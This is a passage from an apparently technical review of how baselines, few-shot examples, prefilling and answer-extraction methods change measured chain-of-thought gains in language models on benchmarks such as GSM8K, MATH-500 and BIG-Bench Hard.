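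An empty reasoning block can mean different things in different products. With thinking off, Qwen3 models leave the block empty and often reason in the reply. Newer Claude models return a block with no text by default, even when they have reasoned at length, because Anthropic hides the reasoning. It still charges for the hidden reasoning. When Claude skips thinking on a simple request, it returns no block. Google also returns only the final output by default, but its usage data lists thinking tokens separately, and that count is better evidence of reasoning than the visible text.

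If a model's thinking is always on, asking for a direct answer can shorten the reply without removing the reasoning before it. A reply of just "50" would look like a direct answer, although the model may have written hundreds of tokens to reach it. A baseline made of such replies already includes reasoning, as the direct answers that Meincke and colleagues collected from o3-mini and o4-mini probably did.

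## November 2026: the gain measured against requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues measured the gain from chain-of-thought in 36 models against two baselines, requested answers and forced answers. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model appeared to gain more.

### Thirty-six models in three conditions

The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Ariel and colleagues then repeated the experiment on six more open-weight models, four of which had 70 billion parameters or more, and on the commercial Qwen4-Max. They switched off the thinking mode of every model that had one.

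Each model answered every question under three conditions: the "Let's think step by step" prompt, the requested baseline, and the forced baseline. Both baselines used the same prompts, which asked for only the final answer.

The questions came from GSM8K (all 1,319 test problems), MATH-500 (the 398 problems with numeric answers) and BIG-Bench Hard (25 of its 27 subtasks, run on 28 of the 29 panel models). The team held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished analysing the others, to test their conclusions on new data.

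Small changes to a prompt's wording or layout can change a model's accuracy, so the team ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results. The gains were very consistent across templates. On GSM8K, for example, stable differences between models accounted for 98% of the variation in gains, and the choice of template accounted for the other 2%.

The results below use strict scoring, which requires the answer box, unless they mention content scoring.

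### How often the models answered at length

A model's long-answer share, w, is easy to measure because counting the requested answers over 16 tokens doesn't require an answer key or reading the replies. However, a long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since a model may just restate the question. To find out how often long answers contain reasoning, the team had Claude Opus 5 read a random sample of 2,525 requested answers and check each for at least one step towards the answer that the question did not already state.

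| Benchmark | Average w | Long answers with reasoning | Implied share of all answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 63% | about 27% |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 68% | about 29% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 44% | about 14% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which is reasonable because at most 1% of the short answers contained a step. On average, the panel models reasoned in more than a quarter of their answers to mathematics questions after being told to give only the final answer.

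On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% to 100% across models, with a median of 31%. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks, gave long answers to 76% of the questions on each. All 80 of its long answers in the judge's sample contained reasoning, so for this model w is a good measure of reasoning and not just an upper limit.

The judge's labels are somewhat uncertain. Two people labelled 150 of the same answers. The judge agreed with one of them 84% of the time and with the other 85%, while the two people agreed with each other 82% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether some extra text amounted to a reasoning step.

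Because w counts the whole reply, it also includes any explanation after the answer, which can't have helped the model reach that answer. Counting only the tokens up to the end of the first answer box lowers the average on GSM8K from 43.5% to 39.3%. Most of the extra text therefore comes before or inside the box, where it could affect the answer.

### One sentence in the prompt

How often a model reasons in the requested baseline depends heavily on the wording of the request. Ariel and colleagues reran the two mathematics benchmarks with four wordings of the sentence that asks for the final answer. They also tested prompts with no instruction about working, and prompts that said "Do not show any working under any circumstances."

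On GSM8K, w was 1.00 when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and still 0.33 when it forbade working outright. Average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests.

The rewording is good evidence that long answers raise the requested baseline, because it compares each model with itself on the same questions. In 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, w changed by at least 20 percentage points across the four wordings, and requested accuracy rose with w in every one. If the wordings had made the questions easier in some other way, forced accuracy should have risen too.

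Average accuracy on GSM8K was 6.8 to 17.8 points higher with requested answers than with forced answers, depending on which of the four wordings was used. Changing the wording reversed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs under the requested baseline, but in only 1% under the forced baseline. Two evaluators who both say they "asked for a direct answer" may therefore have used quite different baselines.

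These results also explain why the average long-answer shares are so much lower than the figure from Lei and colleagues, who found explicit inference in 99.7% of open-ended replies with thinking off. The prompt Lei and colleagues used gave no instruction about showing working, so their figure is comparable to the w of 1.00 from Ariel and colleagues, not to the 43% average.

Lei and colleagues' rate under a strict request, 62%, is nearly twice the w of 0.33 that Ariel and colleagues found when they forbade working. Using length as the measure can't explain the difference, because w overestimates reasoning. The choice of models probably explains much of it. Nearly a third of the open-ended replies in Lei and colleagues' study came from Qwen3-4B, which reasoned in 97.8% of its replies. The 62% also covers the harder MATH problems, while the 0.33 is for GSM8K alone.

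### Deriving the correction

If a model's requested answers are a mixture of reasoned and direct answers, w should show how much of its gain the requested baseline hides. Let C be the model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The requested baseline is then a weighted average:

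R = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

C − R = C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues therefore multiply the model's gain over the forced baseline by 1 − w. They call the product the corrected gain and use it to estimate the model's gain over requested answers.

Suppose that two models both score 50% when forced to answer directly and 90% with chain-of-thought. Both gain 40 points over the forced baseline. One has a w of 0.1 and the other has a w of 0.8:

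| | Model with w = 0.1 | Model with w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy (F) | 50% | 50% |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy (C) | 90% | 90% |
| Gain over forced baseline | 40 points | 40 points |
| Requested accuracy (R) | 54% | 82% |
| Gain over requested baseline | 36 points | 8 points |

Written steps help both models equally, but an evaluator using the requested baseline would conclude that they help one more than four times as much as the other. When w is 1, the formula gives a gain of zero for every model, however much it relies on written steps. Chen and colleagues found roughly this result for ChatGPT on GSM8K when the baseline was the question alone.

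Real answers only approximately fit the formula's assumptions. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. The long answers therefore achieved about 70% of full chain-of-thought's improvement over forced answers. On the questions that models answered briefly, 24.3% of requested answers and 27.9% of forced answers were correct.

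In both cases, the requested answers were somewhat less accurate than the formula assumes, so the true requested baseline should usually be lower than the formula's, and the true gain higher.

The formula also assumes that chain-of-thought helps as much on the questions a model answers at length as on those it answers briefly. Without this assumption, the same algebra gives (1 − w) times the gain on the briefly answered questions alone. The two versions of the formula can give different results because models write more on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues used each version to choose which models should use chain-of-thought, and the choices were about equally good.

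### Qwen4-Max on MATH-500

The largest test of the formula on a single commercial model used all 398 numeric MATH-500 questions and eight templates. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions and gained 16.0 points from chain-of-thought over the forced baseline (95% interval 12.5 to 19.5). The formula therefore predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over the requested baseline. The actual gain was 2.7 points (1.5 to 3.9).

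The gain was 2.7 points against requested answers, less than one-fifth of the gain against forced answers. The model, one of the strongest, usually wrote out steps without being asked to, and it did much worse when it couldn't. Someone who saw only the 2.7 points might wrongly conclude that it no longer needs written steps for competition mathematics.

Qwen4-Max also answered 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks with all the templates:

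| Benchmark | w | Requested | Forced | Chain-of-thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The gains are in points, and w on HotpotQA counts only answers longer than 64 tokens. The formula came within half a point on every benchmark except BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the error there came from formatting, since content scoring reduced it from 1.9 points to 0.3.

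On GSM8K, the gain over forced answers was also small, so both explanations for shrinking gains apply to the same model. The model now barely needs written steps for grade-school problems, and on harder problems, comparing against requested answers misses most of the benefit of writing them.

### Which of two models gains more

Because w differs so much between models, the choice of baseline can change how they rank. On GSM8K with content scoring, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gained 60.6 points over its forced answers, and Mistral Large 3 gained 40.6. Llama gained 38.8 points over its requested answers, and Mistral gained 40.4. Llama's 20-point lead disappeared because it gave long answers to 41% of the questions, while Mistral did so for 0.3%.

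The 29 panel models form 406 pairs, and the 28 on BIG-Bench Hard form 378. Ariel and colleagues counted the pairs whose order differed between the two baselines. To find the cause, they split the difference between each model's requested and forced accuracy into a part from long answers and a part from short ones, then counted how many of the reversals each part could produce alone.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed | Reversed by long answers alone | Reversed by short answers alone | Pairs misordered after the correction |
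|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83 (20%) | 58 | 12 | 48 |
| MATH-500 | 84 (21%) | 66 | 13 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict scoring | 68 (18%) | 27 | 45 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content scoring | 85 (22%) | 77 | 5 | 47 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, long answers alone explain 70% to 79% of the reversals. They also account for 92% of the variance across models in the gap between requested and forced accuracy on GSM8K, and 83% on MATH-500.

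On BIG-Bench Hard, models often left out the answer box when they replied briefly. Under strict scoring, this formatting problem lowered their requested scores and made the benchmark appear to be an exception. With content scoring, long answers explain about 90% of the reversals there.

The last column of the table compares the order of models by corrected gain with their actual order by gain over the requested baseline. The correction removed about 70% of the reversals on MATH-500 but only about 40% on GSM8K. Raising the cutoff for a long answer from 16 to 32 tokens reduced the number of GSM8K pairs still misordered after the correction from 48 to 21. Many GSM8K replies of 17 to 32 tokens probably contain a short sentence around the answer and no useful working. The judge's labels support this, because the share of a model's answers with actual reasoning predicted the difference between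 its baselines better than w did.

Many of the pairs that changed order had clearly different gains, so the reversals matter. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of them changed order. Chance variation between templates isn't enough to explain the reversals, since switching to a different random template changed the order of only 4% to 8% of pairs.

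The figure of one pair in five is rough. When the researchers resampled whole model families to see how much the result depended on their choice of models, the share of pairs that reversed ranged from 7% to 35% on MATH-500. Reversals also occurred between models from the same family, in 25 of the 88 such pairs on MATH-500.

The baseline also matters when a developer's own thinking mode replaces a chain-of-thought prompt. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models with thinking switched on. On GSM8K, switching between the two baselines changed which model gained more from thinking in 11 of the 28 pairs of models. Seven of the eight models were from Qwen, so this may not be typical of other developers.

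### Larger models that rarely reasoned

Unprompted reasoning is common in the requested baseline, but not universal. Among the six additional models, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B almost never gave long answers on GSM8K. A large model's w can also differ greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 70B had a w of 41% on GSM8K and 8% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had 10% on GSM8K and 39% on MATH-500.

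The published results for these six models allow a further test of the formula. These are the gains on MATH-500 with content scoring:

| Model | w | Gain over forced | Gain over requested, by the formula | Gain over requested, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.0% | 59.4 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.1% | 57.1 | 37.6 | 51.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11.2% | 46.5 | 41.3 | 40.9 |
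| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9% | 42.9 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.7% | 37.4 | 37.1 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 38.5% | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |

The formula is accurate to within 1.5 points for Mistral Large 3, Llama and DeepSeek, but it is off by 14 points for Ministral 3 14B. That model wrote long answers to a third of the questions, but they raised its overall accuracy by only 5.6 points over forced answers. If they had been as good as chain-of-thought answers, the increase would have been nearly 20 points. A high w therefore doesn't guarantee a large distortion, since the long answers may contain little or poor reasoning.

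The 10-point error for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B must have another cause, because this model hardly ever gave a long answer.

### Where the correction failed

The formula did not help on HotpotQA, the benchmark the team had held back. The two baselines ordered 84 of 406 pairs differently there, about as many as on the other benchmarks, and the correction left 88 misordered.

Length is a poor sign of reasoning on HotpotQA. On average, 37% of answers were longer than 16 tokens (w), but only 20% of those contained a reasoning step. A long name or a sentence around it could easily exceed 16 tokens. When the cutoff was raised to 64 tokens, the limit in HotpotQA's forced baseline, most answers above it did contain reasoning, but only 13% of all answers with reasoning were that long.

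The gain being corrected was also small. For the median panel model, chain-of-thought added 1.6 points over requested answers and 0.7 over forced ones. When gains are this small, minor differences in formatting or phrasing can change the order of two models. Switching to another template reversed the order of about 13% of pairs.

Ariel and colleagues recorded their predictions before checking HotpotQA on new templates. They correctly predicted that changing the baseline would reverse more pairs than changing the template. They also predicted that answers over 64 tokens would account for at least half of the variation in the difference between baselines, but these answers accounted for only 2%. The link between long answers and distorted gains is therefore well supported for mathematics but does not extend to every kind of question.

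### What starting the reply changes

Starting a model's reply for it can change its answers even when it would not have reasoned otherwise. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions. With content scoring, it got 36.2% right when asked for an answer and 50.7% right when the researchers began the answer for it. Reasoning in the replies to requests can't explain this gap, because it would have raised the 36.2% score.

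Qwen3.5-122B-A10B behaved similarly. With content scoring, its accuracy rose from 40.2% with requested answers to 51.2% with forced ones on GSM8K, and from 46.3% to 55.9% on MATH-500. Content scoring doesn't require an answer box, so the model's tendency to omit the box doesn't explain the difference.

The model might instead have worked out the answer inside the box, as Lei and colleagues saw in some replies from another Qwen model. This is unlikely because strict scoring, which rejects a box with a calculation in it, gave Qwen3.5-122B-A10B the same forced accuracy as content scoring. The cause remains unknown.

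For models like these, chain-of-thought looks less useful against the forced baseline than against the requested one. The correction can't fix this, because multiplying by 1 − w can only reduce a gain.

Such large effects are not typical. The best check is to compare a model's short requested answers with its forced answers to the same questions, since neither has much room for written steps. In the median panel model, the short requested answers were 0.1 points less accurate than the forced answers on MATH-500 and 3.4 points less accurate on GSM8K. Without Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the panel model with the largest difference, 17% to 18% of pairs were still reversed on the three main benchmarks.

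Forcing can also create formatting errors. On BIG-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 19.8% in the forced baseline under strict scoring and 65.8% under content scoring, because it often wrote an option in a form that strict scoring rejects. Its gain over the forced baseline was 69.1 points under strict scoring and 26.4 points under content scoring. To check whether such errors had caused the reversals, Ariel and colleagues ran the panel again on BIG-Bench Hard and allowed only valid options as forced answers. The baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs.

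In other settings, a prefilled opening improves formatting. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) scored models on multiple-choice questions by the first token of their reply, which left no room for written reasoning with or without a prefill. Starting the reply with a fixed phrase raised accuracy for every model tested, by an average of 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. The improvement came from making the models more likely to begin with their chosen option.

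Because of these effects, neither the gain over a forced baseline nor the gain over a requested one isolates the benefit of written steps. When the two gains differ, a high w suggests that the requested baseline contains reasoning, while a w near zero suggests that the cause is formatting or prefilling.

Some commercial models do not allow this comparison. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to skip preambles and enforce a format, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reject requests that include a prefilled reply. Ariel and colleagues could test Qwen4-Max because Alibaba's interface still accepts prefilled replies.

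## 2025–2026: what examples in the prompt do to a model that already reasons

Commercial models that reject a prefilled reply still accept solved examples, so a few-shot prompt can still shape their answers. Few-shot prompting is older than chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 made it popular and claimed that larger models often gain more from examples. Ariel and colleagues include that claim in a list of published claims about which models benefit from a technique. The models of that time probably rarely wrote out their reasoning unprompted, so examples had little reasoning to disrupt. Many current models do write out their reasoning unprompted, and examples can change that behavior.

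Answer-only examples show short replies, and a model that copies them stops writing out its reasoning steps. With worked examples, the model still writes steps, but the examples show them in a style other than its own. The method used to extract answers from the model's output can hide or exaggerate the effect of either kind of example.

### Five answers without working

Ariel and colleagues placed five GSM8K questions, each with only its boxed answer, before the test question in both the requested-answer and forced-answer baselines. On average over the 29 panel models, the examples lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.67 points and raised that of forced answers by 2.87 points.

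The two results have opposite signs because the examples nearly ended unprompted reasoning. The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7% without examples (w) to 4.0% with five examples, and it fell in 28 of the 29 models.

An invented model shows how this reverses the result. Suppose it gets 25% of questions right when it goes straight to the answer and 50% right when it writes out steps. When asked for only the answer, it still writes steps on 40% of the questions, so its requested accuracy is:

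0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35%

Now suppose that five examples improve its direct answers slightly, from 25% to 28%, and also stop it from writing steps:

| Baseline | No examples | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 35% | 28% | −7 points |
| Forced | 25% | 28% | +3 points |

The examples improve direct answers by 3 points in both rows. In the requested baseline, the model had also gained 10 points from writing out steps, and it loses those points when the examples are added. In the forced baseline, it had no room to write steps, so only the 3-point improvement shows.

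The measured averages fit this account. The examples narrowed the gap between requested and forced accuracy by 8.54 points. In the rerun with reworded requests, requested answers were 8.0 points more accurate than forced ones under the first wording. If the gap in the main run was similar, the examples removed practically all of it. Results for individual models also fit. The models whose long-answer share fell furthest tended to be those whose result changed sign, though the correlation was only moderate (0.44, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.75).

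Formatting can't explain much of the difference on GSM8K. Without examples, the median model's requested accuracy was 27.9% under strict scoring and 28.7% under content scoring, and its forced accuracy was 25.9% under both.

Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. Anyone who plans to simply ask these models for the answer should expect the examples to lower accuracy on such problems. The forced figure is the one to use for judging whether examples help a model answer without written steps. An evaluator who saw only the loss of 5.67 points might conclude that the examples had confused the models, when their main effect was to shorten the replies.

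The choice of baseline also affects model comparisons more when measuring the gain from examples than when measuring the gain from chain-of-thought. Changing the baseline changed which of two models gained more from the examples in 181 of 406 pairs on GSM8K (45%), compared with 20% for chain-of-thought. On BIG-Bench Hard, it did so in 99 of 378 pairs (26%). Switching to another template within the requested baseline reordered only 10% and 7% of pairs, respectively.

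Measuring the gain from examples against forced answers can lead a team to give examples to the wrong models. Suppose a team gives examples to the third of its models that gained most by this measure, then runs those models with ordinary requests. In Ariel and colleagues' data, this mismatch led to a loss of 7.9 points per chosen model on GSM8K and 3.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

These results also affect comparisons between newer and older papers. Wei and colleagues used answer-only examples as their baseline in 2022. On a model that reasons by default, that baseline would be much closer to forced answers than to requested ones, because the examples leave so few long answers. A gain over answer-only examples is therefore not comparable to a gain over a plain request, even if both papers call their baseline "standard" or "direct" prompting.

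### A 20-point gain in formatting

With the same design on BIG-Bench Hard, five answer-only examples raised requested accuracy by 21.72 points and forced accuracy by 5.65 points under strict scoring.

Most of the larger gain came from formatting. Examples raised the share of requested replies that followed the required format from 56.0% to 99.0%. When Ariel and colleagues also counted correct answers in the wrong format, the gain in the requested baseline fell from 21.72 points to 1.42.

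Better formatting may also explain some of the 5.65-point gain in the forced baseline. Without examples, the median model's forced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 40.8% under strict scoring and 56.0% under content scoring, so better formatting could have raised the strict score considerably.

On this benchmark, the models also had less reasoning to lose, because they wrote out steps about half as often as on GSM8K. That may be why content scoring still shows a small gain rather than a loss.

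Examples do not always fix a model's answer format. With five examples in the prompt and the start of its reply written for it, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash still put no answer in 20.0% of its answer boxes on BIG-Bench Hard.

### Worked examples against the question alone

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues tested whether worked examples can hurt a model's performance even though they don't stop it from reasoning. Their paper, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models on GSM8K: Mathstral 7B, which Mistral trained specifically for mathematics; Qwen2.5 7B, a general model with strong mathematics scores; and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without special training in reasoning.

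They drew worked examples at random from GSM8K's training set and put between one and sixteen in the prompt, averaging the results over ten runs. They compared these prompts with the question alone and with zero-shot CoT. They also built prompts from solutions that the models themselves had written. For each kind of example, the table gives the best result that any number of examples achieved:

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
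|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own solutions | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| Its own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral scored 9.6 points lower with the best dataset prompt than when given only the question. Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce Mistral's official figure of 77.1% with worked examples, and even that figure is 6.7 points below the question-only score.

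The evidence for Qwen is weaker than the paper suggests. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with dataset examples, a loss of 5.2 points. But they leave out a column of their own results in which it scored 87.6% with four examples, so the smallest loss was only 1.0 point.

Dataset examples did help Llama, raising its accuracy by 13.0 points over the question alone, but the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised it by 14.1. The examples helped by getting Llama to reason properly, which it could do without them.

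One of Llama's replies shows what went wrong without examples in the prompt. The problem asks how much water is in a mixture of 10 litres of orange drink, two-thirds of it water, and 15 litres of pineapple drink, three-fifths of it water, after a litre of the orange drink is spilled before mixing. Mathstral worked out 6 litres of water from the orange drink and 9 from the pineapple drink, and answered 15. Llama began its reply with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through the explanation, and then returned to 16. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to bring out the contrast, and Llama sometimes reasons before it answers. But this reply illustrates why a long explanation can be of little use if it comes after the answer.

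Llama's 67.3% is still far above the 18.5% that Sprague and colleagues got from the same model on GSM8K when they kept its direct answers short. Much of the 67.3% must therefore come from unprompted reasoning.

A few-shot baseline can also exaggerate a gain. Zero-shot CoT improves Mathstral's accuracy by 2.3 points over the question alone, but the improvement appears to be 11.9 points when the baseline is the best prompt with dataset examples, because unsuitable examples lower that baseline. Developers often evaluate new models with worked examples, so a researcher who compares a new method with an official score may overstate how much the method adds.

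The paper appeared in August 2026, but all three models date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters. These effects could be much larger or smaller in current flagship models.

### Copying someone else's solutions

Mathstral's loss could have come from the extra text in the prompt or from the way the examples were written. The prompts that use the model's own solutions as examples help separate these causes. To build them, Pushkin and colleagues had each model solve all 7,500 training questions and kept the solutions with correct final answers.

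Mathstral scored 83.3% with eight of its own solutions in the prompt, almost the same as with the question alone. With eight human-written solutions from the dataset, it scored at most 74.2%. Both prompts contained eight solved problems from the same training set, so the presence of examples can't explain the loss, which probably came from the style of the human-written solutions.

Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples guide a model to reason, but they also distract it by leading it to imitate a style and format that are not its own. If the model already reasons, the examples add little guidance but still distract it.

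Llama's results show that a model can also copy flaws from its examples. With its own solutions as examples, Llama reached at most 77.7% accuracy, compared with 80.3% with the dataset's solutions. Solutions that Llama wrote after "Let's think step by step" were the best examples of all, raising accuracy to 84.4%. For the solutions written without that phrase, cutting off text after the solution and removing examples with gaps in the reasoning raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The same changes made almost no difference for Mathstral or Qwen.

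### One example, 3.0% or 86.9%

The method used to extract the final answer changed some of these few-shot scores far more than the examples did. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the final number. Pushkin and colleagues applied two extraction methods to the same solutions. One looked for the last occurrence of that pattern in the reply, and the other gave the model a second prompt asking it to state only the final number.

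These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B with dataset examples and no instruction about the format:

| Examples | Accuracy, by pattern | Replies without a valid answer, by pattern | Accuracy, by second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

With one example, the model nearly always solved the problem in its own format, so the software could not find the answer. Only 3.5% of the replies contained a valid answer, and about 86% of those were right, which is almost exactly the second prompt's accuracy across all replies.

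Qwen's accuracy in the first column rose by 78 points between one example and sixteen because the model learned to write the hash signs. The last column shows that its solutions became slightly less accurate, so the first column alone overstates what Qwen learned from the examples.

Llama's results followed the same pattern. With one example, it scored 10.6% when graded by the hash signs and 78.0% when graded by the second prompt. Mathstral's scores were much closer, 60.8% and 72.2%, because one example was enough for it to copy the format in most of its replies.

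This difference may help explain why Mathstral lost the most accuracy. It adopted the dataset's writing style almost at once, whereas Qwen mostly kept its own until it had seen several examples. With an added instruction to follow the format, Qwen complied after a single example, and its accuracy by the second prompt fell from 86.9% to 83.4%, as one would expect if adopting a foreign style lowers accuracy. However, Qwen did best with four examples, even though it was already copying the format in more than half of its replies.

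### What examples add to an instruction

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of what worked examples add once a model has been told to reason. All their prompts, including those without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They tested recent models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, along with a few older ones, on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH.

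They first found an extraction error that lowered the scores of prompts without examples. Two widely used evaluation programs, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. In one reply, the box contained the correct answer, 6, but the software extracted 12. Worked examples reduced such errors because they ended with a sentence that stated the answer, and the models copied this ending.

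With the original software, worked examples seemed to help. When Cheng and colleagues instead extracted the number in the box, the prompt without examples did best. This comparison was uneven because they corrected only the scores without examples. Their later tests are better evidence because they used the corrected method for every prompt.

Each prompt in those tests contained eight worked examples, chosen by one of seven methods that ranged from random selection to favouring complex or varied problems. For most of the recent models, none of these prompts was clearly better than the instruction alone, and many were worse. Changing the number of examples made little difference. On GSM8K, some prompts scored about 0.2 points higher than the instruction alone, a difference small enough to be chance. On the harder MATH problems, nearly all of them scored lower.

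This agrees with Pushkin and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to benefit greatly from examples because dataset examples raised its accuracy compared with the question alone, but they slightly lowered its accuracy compared with a prompt to think step by step.

Worked examples did clearly raise the accuracy of some weaker models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B, even with corrected extraction. Size alone does not explain which models benefit, because Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples while two older 7B models did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that developers have since trained models on so much written reasoning that examples no longer teach them anything new.

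The examples might also have been too simple for strong models. To check, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the ordinary examples, but usually no better than the instruction alone. There were a few exceptions, such as when Qwen2.5 72B received six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions on MATH.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples. Their best evidence is that replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" lowered accuracy only slightly in most cases, and Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did a little better with the damaged version. They also plotted attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and found that the weights on the examples were low in Qwen2.5 7B.

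"Ignore" is probably too strong, though. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Its accuracy stayed at about 86% while the examples changed which questions it missed. Any change to a prompt can have some effect like this, so the result doesn't prove that the model used the examples' content. Still, a model's answers to a particular question can differ considerably between two prompts with equal scores. Mathstral clearly did not ignore its examples, since it lost almost 10 points with them.

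### Examples for models with built-in reasoning

DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025), a model that reasons before it replies, is an early source on how examples affect such models. According to Ariel and colleagues, it reports that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's performance and recommends prompts without examples. Their list of published claims marks both the baseline and the number of prompts behind this finding as "not stated", so the advice is useful as a warning but gives no reliable estimate of the loss. The finding also doesn't show whether examples shorten R1's reasoning, impose an unsuitable style or have some other effect.

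The effect of examples may depend on the model's developer as well as the task. Rudyk and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing Python functions. Qwen models still benefited from few-shot prompts, while newer GPT models gained less from structured prompting techniques or lost accuracy.

### Tasks that only the prompt defines

A GSM8K question contains everything a model needs to solve it, so examples can add little beyond the format. For some other tasks, the model can't know what to do until the prompt shows it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied such a task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* and found that examples still help strong models when those models have little or no room to reason in writing.

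In this task, the researchers place sixteen fruits on a four-by-four grid and move at random from one square to a neighbouring one. The model sees the names of the fruits along this path, a list of 48 to 80 words. It then sees six pairs of fruits, such as "lime" and "cucumber", and has to complete a seventh. In each pair, the second fruit lies two squares to the right of the first. The prompt does not explain this rule, and it neither shows nor mentions the grid.

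Each demonstration is a problem of this kind with its own path, pairs and answer. The fruits are in new positions each time, so the model can't simply copy an answer. The researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, even though it still includes the six pairs for the problem at hand.

Demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. The researchers then tested three commercial models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. They told each model to reply with exactly one fruit and no explanation, and limited replies to 16 tokens. They turned reasoning off where they could, but ran Gemini at its "low" setting, so it may have reasoned a little. Demonstrations helped all three models, and GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations.

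Some of the improvement came from guessing by elimination. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the fruit in the question rule out 13 of the 16 fruits. A model that guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time without using any information about the map. With more demonstrations, models became more likely to choose one of those three.

To see how much the shortcut mattered, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the path in the question, which removed the information about the map. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3 models barely fell, so they had probably relied mainly on elimination. The commercial models did clearly worse, so they had also used the map. Elimination followed by a guess could not have produced a score above 80% in any case.

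The content of the demonstrations mattered here, unlike in Cheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. The Qwen3 models did much worse when the researchers removed the paths or the pairs, or replaced the answers in the pairs with random fruits. Demonstrations based on maps of a different shape still helped, so the models must have learned something more general than a single layout.

Measurements inside the Qwen3 models suggest that the demonstrations taught the models to use something they had already worked out. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which fruits were neighbours, and it did so about equally well with and without demonstrations. The models had therefore formed a rough map from the path even without demonstrations. When the researchers erased this information, the predictions got worse by a larger amount if the prompt contained demonstrations.

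This supports using examples when a model has to answer immediately. It does not show that a model free to reason needs them, since it might work out the rule from the six pairs alone.

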